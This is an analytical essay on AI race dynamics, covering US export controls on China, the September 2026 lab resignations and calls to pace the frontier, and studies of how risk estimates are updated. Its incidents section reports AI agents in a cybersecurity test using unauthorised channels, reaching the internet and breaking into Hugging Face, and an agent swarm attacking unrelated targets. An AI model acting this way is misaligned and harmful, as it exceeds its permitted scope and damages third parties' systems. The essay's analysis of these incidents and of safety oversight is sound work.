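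In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls mattered more than ever. He first disputed that DeepSeek's low training cost was surprising. Training a model of a given quality was getting about four times cheaper every year, and matching American models would have taken roughly twice what DeepSeek spent. On those figures, DeepSeek's model should have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. If Anthropic spent $40 million on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Amodei said only that it cost a few tens of millions), that would be about $5 million. DeepSeek also had far more hardware than one training run needed, reportedly 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that the major American developers had only two or three times as many.

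His argument depended mainly on scale. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but hardly $100 billion worth. If the controls kept China from getting that many, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while, and they might use them to build better ones and make their lead last. If the controls failed, both sides would have them, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses.

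Amodei did not expect the controls to end the race among American companies. He wrote that in the United States "multiple companies will definitely have the required millions of chips", whatever happened to China. His argument is about which governments will have the most powerful AI, so it could be right even if the controls had no effect on the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for either side. By Amodei's account, the company was not much shorter of chips than its American competitors, so its success can't show that a severe shortage fails to slow a developer, or that shortages force engineers to invent better methods. He thought DeepSeek had probably smuggled some of its chips, though Nvidia said DeepSeek's advances complied fully with export controls. He also argued that the controls were working, because otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only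 the best chips. That suggests the controls changed what DeepSeek bought, but it doesn't show how long they delayed the company.

### How short of chips China is

Chinese companies say they are short of computing power. According to testimony from CSIS, a Washington think tank, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that this was the most severe problem and that tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term. Anthropic quotes another Chinese executive who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge". It adds that the Chinese who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence Washington. But an executive who wants to buy chips may exaggerate the shortage to influence Washington too.

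Production figures are better evidence. An analysis that Anthropic cites found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage can fall even if Huawei makes more chips, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as the controls, so lifting the controls would not by itself put Chinese start-ups level with OpenAI.

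A shortage this severe should produce a larger gap between the countries' models than Epoch AI measured. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls further. If training becomes four times as efficient every year, a developer with one eleventh of the computing power would need about 21 months to match the leader's current model. The average gap since 2023 has been seven months. The comparison is crude because the actual controls are looser than the study assumes, and several American companies share their country's computing power and use much of it to serve customers. But it suggests that Chinese developers have found other ways to keep up. Anthropic names three: talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation.

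### Ways around the controls

At a House hearing in June 2025, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act explained that it would require advanced chips to verify their location and American companies to alert the government when they detect diverted chips (U.S. Congress, 2025). In November 2026, Amodei was still asking for this bill and two other export-control bills, according to thezvi. Scale still limits what smuggling can achieve. Smugglers who supply 50,000 chips could keep one company near the frontier, but they would struggle to supply the millions that Amodei expected the next stage to need.

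Distillation lets a developer benefit somewhat from American chips it doesn't own, because another company has already paid for the expensive training. Chhabra (2025) told senators that Chinese labs, large and small, were using it. How much of their progress it explains is in dispute. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had copied Western models, and he credited its engineers with genuine innovations, mostly in efficiency. By May 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese labs of "large-scale distillation attacks". These statements are compatible, since a company can invent a cheaper way to train models and still copy some abilities from another company's models. But Anthropic sells the models it accuses others of copying, and outsiders can't easily check how much the copying helped.

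American companies partly control this workaround, because nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps private. A constraint on China therefore works better if American companies are already holding back, whereas supporters of the single-rival assumption expect the constraint to come first and American restraint to follow.

Critics of the controls expect Chinese engineers to make up for missing chips with better methods. Anthropic replies that researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so the country with more chips should make more of these improvements. Even if the critics are right, the new methods could also speed up developers in countries with no chip shortage. Amodei expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods quickly and spend the savings on more capable models.

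The critics also predict that the controls will lead China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't start the effort, but they still give Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips more reason to buy Huawei's. Huawei's small output supports Anthropic's position for now, but the critics' prediction is mostly about the longer term, so four years of controls can't refute it.

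Whether other developers take the place of a constrained rival depends on how widely the constraint applies. If the United States had cut off only DeepSeek in early 2025, Moonshot and Z.ai, which both later overtook it, would have remained. A control on all of China avoids that problem but doesn't stop other countries from using Chinese models. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the site, more than American ones. After reports that Washington might restrict Chinese models, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed the idea.

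### Did American companies compete less?

If China were the main source of competitive pressure, American companies should have eased off when China looked most constrained. The best period to examine is between the first controls and R1, when Chinese models seemed less of a threat. Amodei describes companies in those years spending more and more on training and putting every gain in efficiency into smarter models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after OpenAI's GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost customers about a tenth as much. In October 2024, three months before R1, Anthropic also broadened the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival did.

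The pattern was similar in late 2026. Ahmed warned in November that China might be falling up to nine months behind, and that month Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, so it doesn't measure competitive pressure. But an American company that felt less pressure could have used that help to keep its old pace and test more.

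The controls may even have sped up American developers. CSIS thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that without the controls someone would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips in China instead of the United States. If chip factories are already at full capacity, a chip that China can't buy goes to another customer, who may well be American.

It could still be true that holding back one rival reduces one pressure while others remain. American companies might have raced even harder if China had had as many chips as they did, but there is no way to check. Anthropic's *2028* claims only that American companies would "likely" feel more pressure if Chinese labs were close behind. How much the reduction matters depends on how a company responds to having several rivals. If it responds to the total pressure from all of them, weakening one helps a little. If it responds mainly to the nearest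 rival, as in Armstrong's model, slowing a Chinese developer that is seven months behind doesn't reduce the pressure on a company with an American competitor two weeks behind.

Controls can still be worthwhile even if American companies don't slow down. They may keep powerful systems away from a repressive government, or give software maintainers more time before someone releases an open-weight model.

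### September 2026: incidents and resignations

American companies came closest to restraining one another in September 2026, because of how their own systems had behaved. The Indian newspaper Business Standard traces this to July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had used unauthorised communication channels, reached the internet and broken into parts of Hugging Face. Anthropic reported three break-ins of its own the same month. In August OpenAI said that it had temporarily slowed its scaling, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because its next model, Astra, seemed close to what it calls a "critical" level of hacking ability. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level and could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September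 with stronger safeguards.

Three days later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his announcement, which had received 172 million views. Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before, warning that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

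*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports two reactions that show how differently people understood the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On the day Coxon resigned, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Coxon was describing a race between two companies in San Francisco, so constraining China would not have addressed his complaint.

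### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He no longer thought, as he had in 2023, that researchers would have little use for extra time. Two developments had also made him more worried. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

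The first step in his plan was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. One company could do this alone, and he committed Anthropic to it immediately. The next steps were common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and to do more against distillation and the theft of models.

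Within a day, the leaders of three rival American developers had backed him, but they endorsed different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own July proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". He then qualified this, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, because he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

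Musk's version would protect people from misuse, at least for a while, but would do little about the risks that prompted the essay. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were in an internal test. Developing models in private would also make an agreement to slow down harder to trust.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. He also identifies a pressure that doesn't come from any particular rival. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI shares fell in the week after the essay. Altman did, however, say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

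### How China responded

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger the United States. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies were trying to turn a short-lived lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. Liu Dian of Fudan University, whom Global Times also interviewed, argued that established companies can afford audits and safety tests more easily than newcomers, so rules requiring them would slow competitors more than the leaders.

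David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, agreed with Chinese critics that the proposal was regulatory capture, meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves. Global Times pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from new shareholders, and that Anthropic had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's computing services alone. A company can sincerely want a slowdown and also profit from one, so the timing doesn't settle Anthropic's motives. But the spending shows that it expected to keep building larger models.

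The stronger Chinese objection is that Amodei was asking China to accept a limit on the speed of its AI development while the United States continued to restrict China's access to chips and preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably see the speed limit as one more export control. Constraining a country to relieve pressure can therefore make it less willing to join an agreement that would relieve more of that pressure. The two governments still had some contact, however. Amodei later praised the White House for steps it took around the time of a Chinese state visit that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

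### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

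The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Business Standard points out, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things.

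Amodei had called for limits on speed less than three weeks earlier, but the accord contains none. Trump had rejected a slowdown because of China, so fear of China kept a limit on American companies out of the agreement. This is close to the reverse of the single-rival assumption, which is that constraining China would make room for American caution. It is uncertain whether a longer American lead would have changed Trump's mind.

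Several companies at the meeting did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, and the leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir among those who attended. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models, so they could take customers from the signatories if the accord became burdensome to follow. No Chinese developer signed either. This matters little now, because companies can follow the accord without slowing down. If the signatories later added a limit on the speed of development, developers outside the accord would gain on them every month it applied.

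Self-policing also has a poor record among close competitors. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep early genetic engineering from getting ahead of safety research, with Boeing's 737 Max. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result. The accord's outside auditors are meant to catch such concealment, but each company chooses its own.

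### Limits on capability

The companies then discussed stricter rules in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models on one measure and agree on limits that none would cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the latest models at least 45%.

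On 30 November OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals within hours of each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve. Amodei asked for legislation. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is who decides.

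| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Developers, by agreement | The law |
| What triggers a limit | Perplexity, together with other tests | A much more capable model, or an unacceptable risk |
| What must happen next | The developer shows that its safeguards are good enough, starting with people's ability to monitor the model | A wait of 60 to 90 days before the model helps build its successor, and power for the government to block it |
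| Who checks | Not specified | Public agencies or licensed testers |

OpenAI's essay gives unusually direct evidence of where it feels pressure. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It complained of making such decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. That complaint could cover Chinese labs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) names Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, all American, as the rivals that would have to agree. The pause also shows that OpenAI could hold back, at least briefly, while its American and Chinese rivals carried on.

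A limit on perplexity would be easy to work around, because it measures only the first stage of training. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity, nearly all of that progress could still have happened. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which test data it uses, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

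Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. He warned that the measure is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training that it does not capture. The exchange was still useful because each company now knows more about the other.

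### Did development slow?

The public release dates show no general slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, even though it had paused some of its training in between, and Anthropic and Google released new flagships in the same fortnight. These models were probably well into development before September, so their release dates are a poor test of what the companies did after Amodei's essay.

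METR's finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast has a similar weakness. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei published his essay during METR's assessment. Most of the acceleration METR measured therefore came before the essay. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much Anthropic's later measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Postponing the first stage of training for the next model by six weeks would delay them by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Keeping up Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar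 work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are all median estimates with wide uncertainty. They suggest that a company can make a sincere and substantial sacrifice without changing the date very much.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would try to hold China back only if it seemed determined to race regardless, and American development would then continue as slowly as possible. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to negotiate while keeping the export controls. They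 disagree about whether pressure on China makes a deal more likely, which is untested because there has been neither a pause nor a deal.

### The atomic bomb after Germany

The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, its original rival, had dropped out. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and many of the scientists who later joined the project did so because they feared that Hitler would get one first. The Allies also tried to hold Germany back. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sabotaged the plant that supplied heavy water to German researchers, who wanted it for a reactor. By then German officials had decided against building a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies didn't know that.

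In November 1944 an American intelligence mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. They showed that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb ten weeks later and dropped two on Japan in August.

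The work continued after Germany was no longer a rival because fear of Germany had never been the only reason for it. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had discussed the Japanese fleet as the best first target. By late 1944 the government was spending about $2 billion in all on a weapon that might shorten the war with Japan, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

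Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. In 1985 he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity, while others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan and a few feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Historians treat that recollection with some caution because he wrote it down four decades later.

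The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for AI. One government could have stopped it with a single order, whereas several competing companies would have to stop building advanced AI. But the United States was still fighting a war in 1945, which is a stronger reason to finish a weapon than competing for customers is to build AI. Captured papers also proved that Germany had dropped out completely, while export controls have only slowed China, whose developers still release strong models and may have better ones in private. If proof that Germany had dropped out didn't stop the bomb project, a partial constraint on China seems even less likely to stop American AI companies by itself.

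Objectors are in a better position now than Rotblat was. His superiors asked him not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he let them believe he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. Coxon could explain his reasons to millions of people on the day he resigned, and within a week the heads of four rival companies were publicly discussing a slowdown.

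## How the updating of threat models is studied

Nobody can score estimates of catastrophic risk the way a weather service scores rain forecasts. Suppose one team at Alder puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. If ten years pass without one, the evidence favours the first team by only 1.5 to 1, because the first team gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 60%.

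Researchers also see few of the estimates. Companies mostly publish ratings such as "low", and governments keep much of their analysis secret, so outsiders rarely know what a team believed before a rival's release or how much that belief changed afterwards. Most studies therefore look at something easier to observe, such as choices in a game, forecasts of test scores or the wording of policies.

### The race experiment

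In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants were paired, and each played a company racing against the other's. In every round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Races lasted 9.6 rounds on average.

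Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

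Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with the 90% maximum than with the 60% one, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each participant pick one of six coin-toss gambles, from a guaranteed 28 units to a toss for either 2 or 70. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time with the 60% maximum and 56.4% with the 90% maximum. Their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

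The level of risk may still have mattered a little. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10% treatment, whose players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation from the other two treatments. But the researchers ran the treatments one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and 69% of the players in the 10% treatment were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and for the link between paired players.

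The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win. In a nine-round race, that choice carried only a 10% chance of a setback even with the 90% maximum. The player would earn 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe and tying. With the 60% maximum, the average would be 103, so the incentive to choose Unsafe was almost the same in both treatments.

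The rival's last move better predicted what players did. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%. In the preregistered type of analysis, which accounts for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

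The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A player's position is also partly a result of earlier choices, since Unsafe development puts a player ahead. The experiment provides fair evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

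### What a two-player game leaves out

Every participant had exactly one rival throughout. Nobody played alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Like the two-player models, it also can't test the single-rival assumption. With three players, researchers could see whether Alder copies Birch or Cedar when the two behave differently, and what Alder does after one of them drops out.

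The researchers told players exactly how likely a setback was, so players never had to work out how dangerous anyone's technology might be. A setback also affected only the player who suffered it. The experiment is therefore about competitive pressure, which is one input to a threat model, not about how people revise the threat model itself.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, extended the game to as many as five players by using language models instead of people. They ran 180 races with three, four or five players. In each race, all the players were copies of the same small OpenAI model, either GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Adding rivals had no steady effect on either model, and a steady effect would have been hard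 to interpret because the payoffs also change with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player race.

Simulations like this are cheap to run, but it isn't clear whose behaviour they represent. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the averages for seven language models ranged from 17% to 83%. When Pham and colleagues changed the prompt to describe a company's boss as very fond of risk instead of very cautious, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, so a researcher could get almost any result by choosing the description.

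Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the race only 22% of the time. Today's leading models would probably do much better and make more competent choices, but that wouldn't show that executives at OpenAI or Google would choose the same way.

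### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss an imagined crisis and decide what to do as new information arrives. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise the US president. They first learn from intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Later they hear that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants direct government support.

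Participants spent much of their time on how the government could tell whether either claim was true. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants could therefore draw opposite recommendations from the same news, depending on the threat model they already had.

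A questionnaire might have missed this, because whoever writes one has to know in advance which considerations to ask about. But the exercise had no comparison group. Every run began with the Chinese programme and then introduced the American company, so we can't tell how participants would have reacted to the American news alone.

Running more exercises adds less evidence than the number of participants might suggest, because people in the same room influence one another. A run with 13 participants is closer to one observation than to 13. Rich Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours per run, that is about 13 people in each run, but fewer than six runs per scenario on average.

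RAND's participants all advised one government. At least one other tabletop game, first played in 2018, also has people play China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Rivals can then respond to one another, but the runs are harder to compare because each group of players creates its own sequence of events.

### Forecasting panels

Asking the same people the same question twice can show how far each person's view has moved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this with forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The survey included 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) who answered both in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. Between the two rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'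 from 7.50 to 7.89. The averages changed little, but 15% of the participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than one.

The two surveys can't show which news changed the panel's answers. In the nine months between them, Chinese developers released several strong models, and Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and announced Mythos Preview.

The institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about double the best result when the survey opened. If the institute had asked the same people again a week later, it could have measured how much this one result changed their minds.

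Panels can also estimate how a possible development would change a risk before it happens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed 100,000. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Unrelated news can't distort this comparison because only the stated assumption changes between the two estimates.

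People may not revise their beliefs in the way they predict. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a project that could be used to check this. Before the results of a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work came out, 77 forecasters and experts predicted how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Researchers could ask the same people for new estimates afterwards and compare them with those predictions.

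A few forecasts about risk can eventually be checked against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which OpenAI did. But OpenAI controls the ratings, and it removed persuasion from its framework that April, so the forecasts about persuasion risk can never be scored.

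### Reactions to sudden news

A rival's unexpected release during a survey can serve as a natural experiment if the people who answered just before it resemble those who answered just after, and if both groups saw the same questionnaire. In a survey described by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. The organisers updated the scores they showed to respondents, so late respondents had both heard the news and seen a different questionnaire. They may also have been different kinds of people, since those who answer a survey at once are often the keenest.

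It is also hard to find a release that happened on its own. The institute's 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later. In September, the release of GPT-6 Astra, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came within ten days. A change in forecasts between the beginning and middle of that month could be a reaction to any of these.

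Share prices react to news within hours, so fewer other events can affect the result. But the fall in Nvidia's share price after DeepSeek released R1 reflected what investors thought about future profits. We can't infer from it whether anyone thought a catastrophe had become more likely.

Even in a quiet week, a reaction can be misleading if people partly expected the news. Suppose forecasters think Cedar has a 70% chance of catching up this month. They put Cedar's risk at 8% if it does and 3% if it doesn't, so their estimate beforehand is 6.5%. When Cedar catches up, they raise their estimate by only 1.5 points, although the estimates for the two outcomes differ by five points. A researcher seeing this small change might wrongly conclude that the forecasters had ignored the news.

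Researchers usually deal with simultaneous events by subtracting the change in something that the news didn't affect. If estimates for Cedar rise by two points after its release and estimates for another developer, Birch, rise by one, they would attribute only one point to the release. This doesn't work when the developers are rivals, because Cedar's release may put pressure on Birch, and the rise in Birch's estimate could then be part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

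### Comparing versions of company policies

Safety frameworks leave a public record of some revisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) updates a comparison first published in August 2024. For this edition, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. Nine policies contained conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

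The exact wording can matter more than these counts. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's comparable threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. These baselines, like Anthropic's from 2023, stay the same when a rival releases a new model. METR's summary table also has no entry for clauses about competitors, so its totals don't reflect GovAI's finding about the spread of those clauses.

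Policy comparisons also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version about two months after METR examined it. More seriously, researchers can see that a company changed its policy but often can't tell why. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1 and six months after Anthropic broadened its own clause. It's unclear whether either event influenced OpenAI. Dated drafts and internal emails would help settle this, but companies seldom publish them. A company can also change its estimate of a danger without changing its policy.

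### A direct test of the single-rival assumption

Researchers could test the single-rival assumption with an experiment in which people who work on AI risk read a description of three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder leads, Birch is one month behind, and Cedar is six months behind. Alder and Birch are American, and most participants would read a version in which Cedar is Chinese.

Participants would estimate each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe within three years, and the combined risk. They would also estimate how many weeks each developer will spend testing its next model, as a measure of competitive pressure, and how likely each is to reach AGI first. The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of five groups, give them some news, and ask for all the estimates again.

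| Group | News | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Alder is moving its head office | Measures how much people change their answers just because someone asks twice |
| Constraint | Export controls leave Cedar 18 months behind | Tests the effect of holding back a distant rival |
| Lead | Alder and Birch both advance and are now well over a year ahead of Cedar | Tests whether a lead has the same effect as a constraint |
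| American Cedar | A chip shortage leaves Cedar, now described as American, 18 months behind | Tests whether people react differently to a Chinese rival |
| Nearest rival | A chip shortage leaves Birch 18 months behind | Shows how people react when the closest competitor falls back |

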